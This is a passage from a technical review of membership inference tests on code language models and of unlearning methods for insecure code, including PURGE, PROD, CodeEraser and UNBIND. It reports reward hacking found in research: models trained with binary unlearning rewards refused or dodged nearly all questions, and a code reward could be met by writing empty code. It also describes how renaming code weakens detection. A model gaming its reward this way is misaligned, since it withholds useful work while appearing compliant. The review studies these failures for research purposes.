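| Original set, 2024 onwards | 0.578 | 0.571 | 0.590 | 0.786 |
| Late 2025 | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.566 | 0.679 |
| 2026 | 0.738 | 0.737 | 0.542 | 0.730 |

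The AUC for perplexity rose by 0.16 although the models had memorized no more of the members than before. A tester who used code from 2026 as non-members would conclude that perplexity is a fairly good membership test, even though much of its apparent success came from new code being unfamiliar.

The CodeLlama results support the same conclusion. Perplexity had its highest AUC, 0.653, on CodeLlama-13B, yet no public documentation shows that this model was trained on either corpus. It may have been, but nobody can count that AUC as successful detection without knowing whether it was.

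A simple check is to see whether a classifier that sees only the text can separate code that was in the training data from code that wasn't. If it can, as it could for the Java files in Jónsson's study, a high AUC from a membership test proves little.

### Results on better-matched data

Katzy and colleagues tried to remove such differences with a word-counting filter for their 2026 competition, the Poisoned Chalice. Entrants had full access to a model's weights and had to determine whether it had trained on a whole code file. They developed their methods on StarCoder2-3B and StarCoder2-7B. The organisers then scored the entries on unseen files for StarCoder2-3B and for a held-back model, Mellum-4B.

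The files were in Go, Java, Python, Ruby and Rust. Members came from The Stack Edu, a subset of The Stack v2, and non-members came from The Heap, a collection which excludes copies and near-copies of Stack v2 files.

SERSEM won with an AUC of 0.773 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on Mellum. The three baselines (loss, Min-K% and PAC) scored between 0.563 and 0.597 on StarCoder2-3B. The only other entry, CalibratedProbs, adjusts the average log-probability for the variety of tokens in a file. Its developers had measured an AUC of 0.66 on StarCoder2-3B, but it scored only 0.591 in the final.

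SERSEM's success on a second model is encouraging, but both finals drew on the same two collections, so SERSEM's networks may still have learned how the collections differ. The organisers also ranked entries by AUC alone because researchers have not agreed on an acceptable false positive rate. A tester therefore cannot tell from SERSEM's AUC how often they would wrongly accuse a developer by relying on it.

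In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched their samples more closely. They used OLMo 2, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public. Within each type of text, they matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. They rejected a non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences occurred in the training data. A word-counting classifier could not separate the resulting groups, with AUCs within 0.02 of chance.

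Two of the 18 tests tied for the highest average AUC, at only 0.68, and one of them was the old zlib score. ReCaLL fell to 0.46. The benchmark includes little code, with 156 members and 156 non-members in Python and Java. On these samples, the more effective tests averaged 0.59 for Python and 0.64 for Java.

When Shi, Xiang and colleagues replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones, AUCs changed by up to 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for perplexity and fell by 0.31 for zlib. Poor matching can therefore make a test look better or worse than it is.

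The type of text mattered more than the stage of training. For the more effective tests, the average AUC was 0.58 on data from pre-training, 0.75 on data from mid-training (a later stage with selected material) and 0.65 on data from post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions. Three curated sets of mathematics problems caused most of the difference, and without them the averages were 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55.

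Repetition did not explain why those sets were easy to detect. Samples in one of them appeared about 1.5 times each, and the set had an AUC of 0.74, whereas ordinary web pages appeared nine times and had an AUC of 0.62. An error rate measured on uniform programming exercises may likewise be wrong for operating system kernel functions.

### What one exposure leaves behind

Matching samples after training cannot rule out every hidden difference between them. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, avoided this problem by assigning membership at random. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert into the training data. They then reran the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B on that data.

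The Allen Institute had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the replaced passages. This gave the researchers an almost ideal reference model. They measured how much more probable each document was under their own model than under the released one.

A single exposure had a clear average effect. In 85% of 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents, the inserted document's log-probability per token rose more than its partner's. The mean difference was 0.022. But the gains varied so much between documents that the AUC was only 0.767. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test found 3.8% of the members, and dividing each score by an estimate of its noise raised this to 8.8%. Without a reference model, no score had an AUC above 0.57 or found more than 1.6% of the members.

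Results also depended on the source. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each type of document, the plain comparison found 52% of the short posts from Stack Exchange but 5.5% of the arXiv papers. The experiment included no set of program files, so it does not show what share of them the comparison would find.

Repetition made individual documents much easier to detect. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected 6% of arXiv papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. These percentages are rough, because each repetition count had only about 100 pairs and one or two non-members determined the threshold. They still suggest that a test is more likely to detect an insecure function that many projects copied, although a positive result could then come from any of the copies.

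Later training weakens the effect. Documents inserted during the first sixth of the stage kept about 21% of their peak effect at the end of the stage. Post-training left 89% of the average effect, but the AUC fell to about 0.70. A tester who has only the final, instruction-following model can still look for evidence of earlier training.

The researchers also found false positives unrelated to date. ArXiv papers that they never inserted gained 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 that insertion added, apparently because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. When the researchers compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in more than 99.9% of trials. This is a strong reason to take control functions from the same project as the candidate.

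With proper controls, a tester can support a claim about a collection with little data. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, at a 5% significance level. It would take 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with the public checkpoint from before mid-training, which is easier to obtain. A tester may therefore be able to show that a model was trained on a repository's insecure functions as a group without being able to say which ones.

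### Attacks with many reference models

These results may be weak because a single reference model is not enough. The likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, uses many reference models. The attacker trains some models with a sample and others without it, records the sample's loss under each, and checks which group the target model's loss fits better.

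Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters to test these attacks. Under ordinary training, where each model reads its data once, the highest AUC was 0.699, and the attack on the largest model reached only 0.553. Adding reference models soon made little difference, and going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by just 0.2%.

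More repetition had a larger effect. For a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. This fits the better results researchers often report on fine-tuned models.

Even the attack's most confident answers were often wrong. Of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores, 287 were not members. Random selection would have included about 500 non-members, since half of all the documents were members. Answers for individual documents also changed between training runs, and for many documents a different order of training data could reverse the result.

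A correct positive did not mean that the model would reproduce the text, either. Hayes and colleagues estimated that even the easiest of those 713 members to extract would take more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. Their models were small and trained on web text, so the exact limits may not apply to current code models. But the study gives little reason to expect that an outsider with a method that needs less compute could do much better under similar conditions.

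### Rewritten and neighbouring code

A tester may not have the exact text that the model saw. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* examined this case by rewriting the members without changing what they do and leaving the non-members unchanged. The table shows the AUCs on StarCoder2-7B.

| Change to the members | Perplexity | ReCaLL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.830 |
| New formatting | 0.600 | 0.839 |
| Names replaced with synonyms | 0.548 | 0.811 |
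| About half of the lines rewritten | 0.483 | 0.730 |
| Names replaced and about a fifth of the lines rewritten | 0.466 | 0.699 |

Reformatting made little difference, but renaming removed about half of perplexity's small advantage over chance. Values below 0.5 mean that the rewritten members were less predictable to the model than ordinary unseen code, probably because automatic rewriting produces unnatural text. When the researchers rewrote both groups the same way, perplexity's score stayed between 0.577 and 0.605 for the milder changes.

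They also tried having another language model convert every sample into a conventional style before the test. This raised ReCaLL's AUC by 0.125 on average across the eight models on code with both kinds of change, but lowered it by 0.047 on unaltered code. Another risk with insecure code is that the converting model may also repair the flaw.

Yang, Velasco and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Semantically Equivalent Code Transformations Impact Membership Inference on LLMs*, studied the reverse situation, in which a developer rewrites code before training to hide it. They applied 23 rewriting rules to Java code, fine-tuned eight code models on the rewritten code, and tested the models with the original code, using loss, Min-K% and zlib.

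Renaming variables was the most effective rule for hiding the code. On one model, it reduced successful detection by 10.19% and lowered code completion accuracy by 0.63%. No single rule lowered accuracy by more than 1.5%, and applying all the rules together did not hide the code any better. A developer can therefore weaken a test with little loss of accuracy, but cannot defeat it completely this way. Renaming leaves a flaw in place, so a negative result on the original text would not show that the model had never trained on the flaw.

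Similar code can also cause false positives. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They describe a defendant who discredits an auditor's test in court by showing that it performs badly on samples similar to the disputed one. A flawed function closely resembles its repaired version, so the defendant could argue that the model trained only on the repaired one.

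*What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that tests remain unreliable even when close variants count as members, because someone can manipulate the training data to mislead them. This looser definition would also be useless for deciding whether a model saw the flaw or the fix.

### Why an outsider cannot know the false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, on someone's data, make a more fundamental objection. Suppose a tester accuses a developer of training on function x. The relevant false positive rate is the chance that the test would flag x if the developer had trained the same kind of model without it:

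FPR = Pr[the test flags x | the model trained without x]

The probability is over the randomness of training, with x held fixed. To measure it, the tester would have to train many such models. An outsider cannot do this for a commercial model, because the training data and methods are secret and the training would cost too much.

Testers usually estimate the false positive rate by counting how many other non-members the test flags on the one available model. This can differ from the true rate for a sample x, which is how often the test would flag x on models trained without it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model trained without x has a 50% chance of giving x a loss of 0 and a 50% chance of giving it a loss of 1, but always gives other non-members a loss of 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would have a measured false positive rate of zero, but a true rate of 50% for x.

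The same objection applies to the control pairs used to judge a flawed/fixed comparison. If 2% of the controls score higher than the candidate, that figure describes one model's scores on one set of functions. It is a fair estimate of the chance of a false positive only if the candidate would be typical of the controls had the model never seen it.

Some testers try to improve the match with samples from just before and just after the model's training cut-off. This works only for code from around that date, and the developer may have collected the relevant repositories much earlier. Others compare a published text with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text affects the rest of the training data. A model that never trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to an equally plausible alternative, because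 encyclopedias, reviews and fan sites mention it.

Published security flaws also spread when an advisory or tutorial quotes the insecure line and other programmers copy it. A model could then prefer the flawed version to the fixed one without having trained on the original repository.

The objection is strongest for closed models. Banaei and colleagues could compare official OLMo 2 training runs that differed only in data order. Random variation between runs accounted for about 12% of the variance in their main result, so it mattered less than differences between documents. A tester with a public training recipe and enough computing power can therefore estimate what Zhang and colleagues think cannot be estimated for commercial systems.

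### Which remedies work for code that is already public

The most rigorous remedy is a canary, a random string that the owner places in a document before publishing it. Suppose the owner picks one string at random from N possibilities. Later, a tester ranks all N by the loss the model gives them. If the model never saw the chosen string, and the choice did not influence any of its training data, the string is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The chance that it lands in the top k is

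FPR ≤ k/N

If the string was chosen at random from 1,000 possible strings, treating a first-place rank as a positive result gives a false positive rate of at most 0.1%. The tester does not need to retrain the model, because the randomness comes from the choice of string.

A canary added to a file today can show only whether a future model trained on the new version, because the copies developers have already collected don't contain it. However, some insecure code may already contain the equivalent of a canary, such as a randomly generated secret key that a programmer published. A tester who knows how the key was generated can generate thousands of alternatives the same way and rank the real key among them. A high rank would be strong evidence that the model trained on text containing the key, though that text could be a fork or a leak report. A password that a person made up would not work,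 because people do not choose at random.

Zhang and colleagues also accept watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns in the wording of a text, as evidence of training. The owner has to add these before publication too. The cited research detected watermarks when at least 5% of the training text carried the pattern, so one function would be far too small a share to detect.

Their third remedy, verbatim extraction, can work for public code. The tester gives the model a short prompt and checks whether it reproduces a long and unusual passage. The false positive rate is roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. A few dozen tokens with odd names and comments have an enormous number of alternatives, but `db.run(Q + name)` has only a handful, so reproducing it proves nothing. Even a long match is evidence about the flaw only if it includes the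 flawed lines, and a model that has memorized the rest of the file might still produce those lines just because the pattern is common.

### The effect of base rates

Most of a test's positive results can be wrong if few of the functions it checks were in the training data, even when its false positive rate is known. Suppose a test checks 10,000 insecure functions, of which 200 were in the training data (members). It finds 95% of members and wrongly flags 10% of non-members, the rates originally reported for Gotcha. It therefore flags 190 members and 980 non-members, so only about 16% of the flagged functions are members. If 5,000 were members, about 90% of the flagged functions would be members.

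The next table applies other measured error rates to the same imaginary search. It assumes that the rates also hold for insecure code, which nobody has shown.

| Test | Members found | Non-members flagged | True positives | False positives | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gotcha, original experiment | 95% | 10% | 190 | 980 | 16% |
| ReCaLL on Python functions | 28% | 5% | 56 | 490 | 10% |
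| Perplexity on Python functions | 11% | 5% | 21 | 490 | 4% |
| OLMo 2 comparison, one exposure | 3.8% | 1% | 8 | 98 | 7% |
| OLMo 2 comparison, arXiv papers seen eight times | 79% | 1% | 158 | 98 | 62% |

The general rule is

odds after a positive result = odds before the test × (TPR / FPR)

In the example, the odds of membership before the test are 1 to 49. For 95% of positives to be correct, the true positive rate must be about 930 times the false positive rate. A test that found 95% of members would need a false positive rate near 0.1%.

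Testers rarely know the share of members in advance, but searching a similar public corpus can suggest a plausible range. Al-Kaswan and colleagues searched The Stack v2 for a set of Java bugs and found about 19% of them. At that rate, a positive result from a test with Gotcha's original figures would be right about 70% of the time. Reporting this percentage for several plausible shares is more honest than choosing one share.

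### What a tester can properly report

A tester who can see only generated text can report a long, distinctive match, along with the prompts and the number of attempts. Such a match supports the claim that the model trained on that passage or a copy of it. Failure to find a match is inconclusive. If a classifier trained on a shadow model gives a positive result, the tester can say that the target model's output resembles the shadow model's output for code known to be in its training data, but cannot assume that the classifier's error rates are the same on the target.

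With token probabilities, the tester can make a more precise claim, that the model assigns unusually high probability to the flawed code, and give the code's rank among matched controls. The report should also explain how the tester chose the controls and whether a text-only classifier could separate the known members from the non-members. For a single function, the tester can usually conclude only that the result is consistent with training on it. A randomly generated key is an exception, because the tester can calculate the false positive rate directly.

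Access to the weights lets a tester use methods such as SERSEM and prevents a developer from disguising the scores. It does not show how the model would have behaved had it not been trained on the function, so the tester should not draw a stronger conclusion than they would without the weights unless they also have a suitable reference model.

If the training recipe is public and the tester can train a close reference model, the report can include an estimate of how training on the code changed the model. The report should give the true positive rate at a low false positive rate and the share of positives expected to be correct. With a dozen or more well-matched functions, the tester may be able to make a confident claim about the group, but usually not about each function.

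A tester who can search the full training corpus should report which version of the insecure code it contained, how many copies there were and how closely they matched. A developer who withheld a random share of the insecure functions before training can also report how many of the withheld functions the test flags.

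## Selecting the insecure code and unlearning it

Before developers can make a model unlearn insecure code, they need a forget set. Those who have the training corpus can search it for insecure code. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model often doesn't have the corpus, so it has to estimate which insecure functions the model was trained on. It can do this by computing a membership score for every function in a collection of insecure code and putting those that score above a chosen threshold in the forget set.

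### What selection errors cost

A false positive makes the model unlearn a function it was not trained on. Retraining without that function would leave its probability unchanged, so any change that unlearning makes to that probability is damage. The model can predict the function only from patterns it learned from other code, and lowering the function's probability weakens those patterns.

If the selection misses an insecure function, that function stays in the training data, and a model retrained on the data still learns the flaw from it. Approximate unlearning needs only one of several exact copies in the forget set, because it lowers the probability of a text wherever the model learned it. However, a copy with renamed variables or a different structure may keep much of its probability.

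False positives are the larger problem when few of the candidates are members. In the earlier imaginary search, where 2% of the candidates were members, a forget set of 452 functions flagged by Gotcha would contain about 73 that the model had trained on and 379 that it had not. If half of the candidates were members, the model would have trained on about 409 of the 452.

The right threshold depends on the relative cost of the two errors. If p is the probability that a function is a member, unlearning it is worthwhile when

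p / (1 − p) > cost of unlearning a non-member / cost of leaving a member

If leaving a member in place is four times as bad as unlearning a non-member, the developer should unlearn functions whose probability of membership is above 20%. The security labels are a separate source of error, since a function the model was trained on may not be insecure.

Whether the model trained on particular insecure code matters here only if the developer wants to remove that code's influence. A developer who just wants safer output should choose examples of flaws that the model is likely to write, whether or not it trained on those examples.

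### How the forget set affects the rest of the model

The best evidence on the choice of forget set comes from tests on songs and books. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CleanSlate from 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. Each test starts with a request to stop a model from reproducing 50 of these works. A selection method then chooses text for the forget set, and an unlearning algorithm updates the model.

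The researchers slide a window along each work and show the model 100 characters at a time. They call the next 100 characters extractable if the model gives them a probability of at least 0.1%. Good unlearning should make the works requested for removal much less extractable and keep the others about as extractable as before.

The table shows results for one selection method, BM25, which is a standard keyword search. The researchers ran it on part of a pretraining corpus. They used SimNPO as the unlearning algorithm, which trains a model to give the forget set a low probability. HumanEval+ is a set of programming problems.

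| Model | Fall in extractable text, requested works | Fall in extractable text, other works | Change on HumanEval+ (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.3% | 38.4% | +4.9 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 43.1% | 30.8% | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% | 51.2% | +1.2 |
| Nemotron 9B | 14.6% | 14.9% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.6% | 2.1% | −6.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.0% | 2.9% | −0.6 |
| Average | 21.4% | 23.4% | −0.1 |

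On average, the models forgot slightly more of the untargeted works than of the targeted ones. Llama forgot far more of the untargeted works, while Qwen3 became worse at programming and forgot almost nothing.

Even an ideal membership test would not guarantee selective unlearning, although it would avoid some needless damage. When Jha and colleagues put the test passages themselves in the forget set, the models stopped reproducing nearly all the text they were meant to forget, but they also lost much of the other text, and some lost general ability.

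The study also shows why a forget set is hard to complete. Parts of one song, "Never Gonna Give You Up", appeared in at least 147 documents in a single training corpus. Elsewhere, the researchers found its lyrics in a Python file on GitHub and in a restaurant review. Insecure code spreads through forks and tutorials in much the same way.

CleanSlate does not use a membership score in any of its selection methods, so it does not show how well one would work. Insecure code may also be harder to isolate than song lyrics, because a query built by joining strings resembles ordinary code more than a lyric resembles ordinary prose.

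### The GPT-J checkpoint

One public model does combine a membership test with code unlearning: the one whose FriendliAI card mentions "vulnerability-oriented membership inference". It is a modified version of GPT-J-6B, a general language model from the research group EleutherAI. The card gives these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Forget-set selector | Gotcha |
| Forget set | 452 examples |
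| Unlearning method | PURGE with a binary code reward |
| Training | 20 epochs (passes over the data) |
| Generations per prompt | 4 |

The card reports no results, and no accompanying paper or sibling model appears to be public. It includes a request that anyone publishing results state the benchmark version, how they built the selector, the decoding settings, and the Bandit and HumanEval environment. This suggests that the evaluation uses Bandit to count security warnings and HumanEval, the problem set that HumanEval+ extends, to measure coding ability.

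The card doesn't explain why Gotcha was used. GPT-J was trained on the Pile, which is public, so a developer could search the Pile for the insecure code and avoid Gotcha's errors. Gotcha would make more sense if someone had first fine-tuned GPT-J on other code, but the card doesn't mention such a step. It also doesn't give an error rate for the 452 selections.

The meaning of "binary code reward" is also unclear. The reward could be 1 when Bandit finds no flaw in the output, or 1 when the output does not match the forgotten code. Under the first rule, the model would learn to avoid a type of flaw, even in code it never saw. Under the second, it could write the same flaw in different words and still earn the reward.

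Two unlearning methods are called PURGE. The one in *PURGE* (Jawandhia, Ahuja and colleagues, 2026) was designed for image classifiers. At each step, it compares the weight change that would make the classifier forget the unwanted images with the change that would best preserve the others. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the forgetting change that conflicts. This method uses no reward and generates no samples, so it is unlikely to be the one on the card.

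### PURGE with Group Relative Policy Optimization

The other method matches the card's description. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026), in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, based it on GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They tested it on facts about famous people, as follows:

1. Ask the model questions about the person it should forget, and record its answers.
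2. Have GPT-4 extract names and phrases that describe the person, check them by hand, and keep 50 as a forbidden list.
3. Sample a group of new answers to each question.
4. Give an answer a reward of 1 if it contains nothing on the list, and 0 otherwise.
5. Compare each reward with the others in its group.
6. Change the weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the rest less likely.

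Step 5 computes an "advantage" for each answer i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

where rᵢ is the answer's reward and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In step 6, the algorithm limits the size of each update and penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier copy of itself.

Suppose a code model writes four completions for a database task, and one of them is unsafe because it joins strings to build the query. The three safe completions each get a reward of 1, and the unsafe one gets 0. Each safe completion then has an advantage of about 0.58, and the unsafe one has an advantage of about −1.73, so the update mainly discourages the unsafe completion. If the four completions are all safe or all unsafe, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

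This limits what four generations can teach. If the model writes the flaw with probability p, the share of groups that contain both kinds of answer is

1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

If the model wrote a flaw in one of every six attempts, which is about Veracode's average, 52% of groups would be mixed, compared with 4% if it wrote one in every hundred. Training involves 36,160 completions if each of the card's epochs covers all 452 examples, but many of those completions may have no effect.

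Zaradoukas and colleagues tested PURGE on Phi-3-Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The table compares PURGE with NPO, an older method that SimNPO is based on. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the correct answer appears in the model's response.

| Test | Original model | PURGE | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten facts, fill in the blank | 0.483 | 0.428 | 0.296 |
| Forgotten facts, questions | 0.523 | 0.422 | 0.257 |
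| Forgotten facts, adversarial prompts | 0.601 | 0.481 | 0.369 |
| Related facts, fill in the blank | 0.498 | 0.513 | 0.431 |
| Related facts, questions | 0.538 | 0.525 | 0.457 |

PURGE caused much less forgetting than NPO but did little harm to related knowledge. The researchers attribute the weaker forgetting partly to PURGE's smaller forget set, with about 1/22 as many tokens.

The benchmark's loss-based membership score for text about the forgotten people is more relevant to membership inference. It should rise if that text becomes less familiar to the model. The score rose from 40.04 to 40.26 with PURGE, but reached 44.75 with NPO. The researchers count PURGE's result as a success, but a change of half a percent suggests that most of the trace remained.

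PURGE's design would suggest this, because the reward depends only on what the model writes, and PURGE never directly raises the loss on the original text. A code model trained with the same kind of reward could learn to avoid writing string-joined queries and still assign nearly the same probability to the file that contained one.

Zaradoukas and colleagues explain their results with a theorem in which the long-run limit on leakage is the original model's own rate, so it guarantees only that leakage will not end up higher than before. They acknowledge that their reward works on surface wording and may leave knowledge inside the model.

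### What later studies of the reward found

A binary reward treats an answer with one forbidden phrase the same as an answer with ten. Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried two graded alternatives on 20 people. The first declines with the number of forbidden phrases, m:

reward = exp(−m / τ)

The second weights each phrase by how closely it relates to the person, using a version of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. For example, mentioning one of Stephen King's best-known novels carries a larger penalty than mentioning something only loosely connected with him.

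The weighted reward improved forgetting by 37.1% after 500 training steps, while the binary reward took 1,500 steps to reach the same improvement. The weighted reward's final advantage was small (40.2% versus 37.1%), and the differences in final scores were well below the variation between people. The exponential reward finished slightly behind the binary one. With the recommended τ of 0.5, a single forbidden phrase cuts the exponential reward to 0.14, so in practice it is close to binary.

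A developer could base a code reward on the number or severity of an analyser's warnings. This would help when completions contain several flaws, but not when every completion contains the same one.

A more serious problem is that a model can earn the reward without doing anything useful. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes to forget ten people. They wanted the models to answer questions with general information about the topic, without facts about the person.

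With a binary word-matching reward, the two smallest models refused or avoided the question in a median of 98% and 99% of held-out answers. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, refused much less often, but half of its answers still revealed information about the person. Adding a penalty for refusal made the small models more helpful, but leakage rose to 58% in the smallest. Only a reward from another language model that judged both leakage and usefulness consistently produced informative answers with little leakage.

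The usual benchmark did not show these differences. For the 3-billion-parameter model, a reward that explicitly encouraged refusal lowered the forgetting score by 0.26, and the word-matching reward lowered it by 0.32. Both drops look like successful forgetting, although the model trained with the refusal reward refused or avoided almost every question.

An empty completion is the code equivalent of a refusal, and it gives a static analyser nothing to flag. A reward based only on security warnings could therefore teach a model to write less code. Also requiring the program to pass functional tests would prevent this. The security check is still needed, because insecure queries built by joining strings pass the tests too.

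Balbastre and colleagues also had the problem that every answer in a group could earn the same reward. Larger models often named the person in every answer, and increasing the group from 8 to 16 or 32 answers did not help. The researchers had to teach the models some acceptable answers before training could start. Likewise, a code model that always builds queries by joining strings may need examples of parameterised queries before a reward can reinforce them.

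### PROD: moving probability to other tokens

PROD works on a given piece of code and needs no reward. Jiang, Dong and colleagues developed it after finding that older methods made code models almost unusable (*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, 2025). When those methods reached a forgetting score of about 90% on copyrighted files, CodeLlama-7B had lost more than 60% of its coding ability. The models refused to write code, repeated line breaks or produced broken syntax.

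For each token to be forgotten, PROD takes the model's original next-token probabilities and sets that token's probability to zero. It rescales the others, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up at least 80%, and rescales again. PROD then trains the model to match this new distribution.

Suppose that after `db.run(Q` a model gives the probabilities in the second column, which are invented.

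| Next token | Original | Without the plus sign | PROD's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| `,` | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| `)` | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| All others | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |

The comma, which begins the safe version, becomes the most likely choice because the model had already ranked it second. PROD does not check whether code is safe, so it would have promoted another insecure form if that had ranked second.

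The insecure-code task uses 1,916 samples from the security benchmark CyberSecEval, covering eight languages and 50 CWE types. Jiang and colleagues first trained CodeLlama-7B on these samples for ten epochs so that it would learn the code they later tried to remove. After unlearning, they gave the model the code that precedes each flaw and scored its completion on how little it overlapped with the original text and whether a static analyser found a flaw.

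Each method's score is the share of rival results that it matched or beat on both forgetting and coding ability, with a strict improvement on at least one. On insecure code, PROD scored 0.704, NPO scored 0.245, and plain gradient ascent scored 0.133 by raising the loss on the forget set. PROD also scored highest on copyrighted files and outdated library functions. This is good evidence that PROD offers a better trade-off than those methods, but the score does not measure how much coding ability the model lost under PROD.

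The study also doesn't compare the forgetting score with that of a retrained model. An empty completion would score well on both parts, since it overlaps with nothing and contains no flaw. The study aims to make output as different as possible from the forgotten code, which is a reasonable goal for preventing a flaw but doesn't test whether the training data still influences the model.

### CodeEraser: raising the loss on selected segments

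*Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeEraser, a method for unlearning secrets such as passwords and API keys, not security flaws in general. It is meant to remove these strings without disturbing the code around them, so it uses gradient ascent to raise the loss on the secret and ordinary training to keep the loss low on the surrounding code. It also penalises changes in the model's predictions.

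The study is the closest published example of using a score to build a forget set for code. The researchers searched about five million Python files and selected 50,000 samples with sensitive content that the models had memorised. One of their scores is the share of tokens that the model's top prediction gets right. Another measures how much of the generated continuation overlaps with the original.

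The thresholds were set at the average score for code the models had not seen. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the threshold for correct predictions was 41%. An average is a reasonable target for a sample after unlearning, but using it as a membership test could wrongly flag about half of all unseen code as training data.

For the older models, which specialise in Python, the unseen code was in other languages, such as Ruby and Rust. A Python model probably predicts code in those languages less well than unseen Python, which would make the threshold even lower. Taking the candidates from a collection typical of the models' training data reduces the risk of false positives, but a developer without such a collection would need a much stricter threshold.

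On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeEraser reduced memorisation of the selected samples by 93.89% and kept 99% of the model's original performance. It took about 47 seconds per sample. The method should transfer well to hard-coded passwords, because they are both secrets and security flaws. For a query built by joining strings, raising the loss on the flawed tokens would make them less likely but would not determine what replaces them.

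### UNBIND: steering the model as it runs

*UNBIND* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal activations during generation. It uses two directions in the activations of one layer. The first, w, distinguishes forgotten code from retained code. The second, v, is the direction along which a change should most increase the loss on the forgotten code.

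At each token, UNBIND measures how strongly the activation h resembles forgotten code:

a(h) = max(w·h − s, 0)

where s is the average of w·h for retained code. If a(h) reaches a threshold, UNBIND replaces h with

h′ = h − κ · a(h) · v

where κ sets the strength of the change. Otherwise it leaves h alone. This selectivity is essential. When the researchers applied v to every token, the models solved none of the problems in MBPP+, a set of basic programming tasks, in three of four experiments.

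Shan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and CodeLlama-7B on 300 Python examples to forget and 8,280 to retain. They also trained versions without the 300 examples to serve as retrained models, and tested PROD and CodeEraser on the same data. The table shows the results for Qwen. Reproduction is the overlap between the model's completions and the forgotten code, from 0 to 1. The other columns show the number of problems solved, out of 164 for HumanEval+ and 378 for MBPP+.

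| Model | Reproduction, CodeSearchNet data | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Reproduction, The Stack data | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.485 | 78 | 225 | 0.153 | 91 | 233 |
| Retrained model | 0.091 | 71 | 227 | 0.087 | 87 | 233 |
| PROD | 0.230 | 64 | 212 | 0.137 | 88 | 233 |
| CodeEraser | 0.387 | 82 | 227 | 0.149 | 92 | 236 |
| UNBIND | 0.004 | 76 | 219 | 0.004 | 91 | 236 |

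After unlearning with PROD or CodeEraser, the model still reproduced the forgotten code more easily than the retrained model did. On the CodeSearchNet data, the model also solved 14 fewer HumanEval+ problems after PROD, twice the difference between the original and retrained models. CodeEraser preserved coding ability but removed little, probably because its design suits short secrets and this test required removing whole implementations.

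UNBIND reduced coding ability very little. It also had little effect on related code, raising the loss on similar retained functions by at most 0.5% on Qwen. However, its reproduction score was less than a twentieth of the retrained model's on both datasets, so it over-unlearned relative to retraining.

The researchers' combined score for forgetting and coding ability rewards this excess. On The Stack data, UNBIND scores 98.6 out of 100 and the retrained model only 60.0. The retrained model is the standard for successful unlearning, so its low score shows that the combined score measures suppression.

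Repeated attempts to extract the code show the same pattern. The researchers used several kinds of prompt, some of which included up to 64 tokens of the forgotten code. On The Stack data, the original model reproduced at least 50 consecutive tokens from 188 of the 300 examples. The retrained model did so for 50 examples and UNBIND for one. The retrained model may have reproduced this code because some of the examples were in Qwen's original training data, or because the code was easy to predict.

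UNBIND could suit a company that offers a model only through its own service. It is a poor choice for a model whose weights are released, because anyone can run the model without the steering step and recover the original behaviour. None of these experiments selected code for security flaws.

### Unlearning the flawed lines or the whole file

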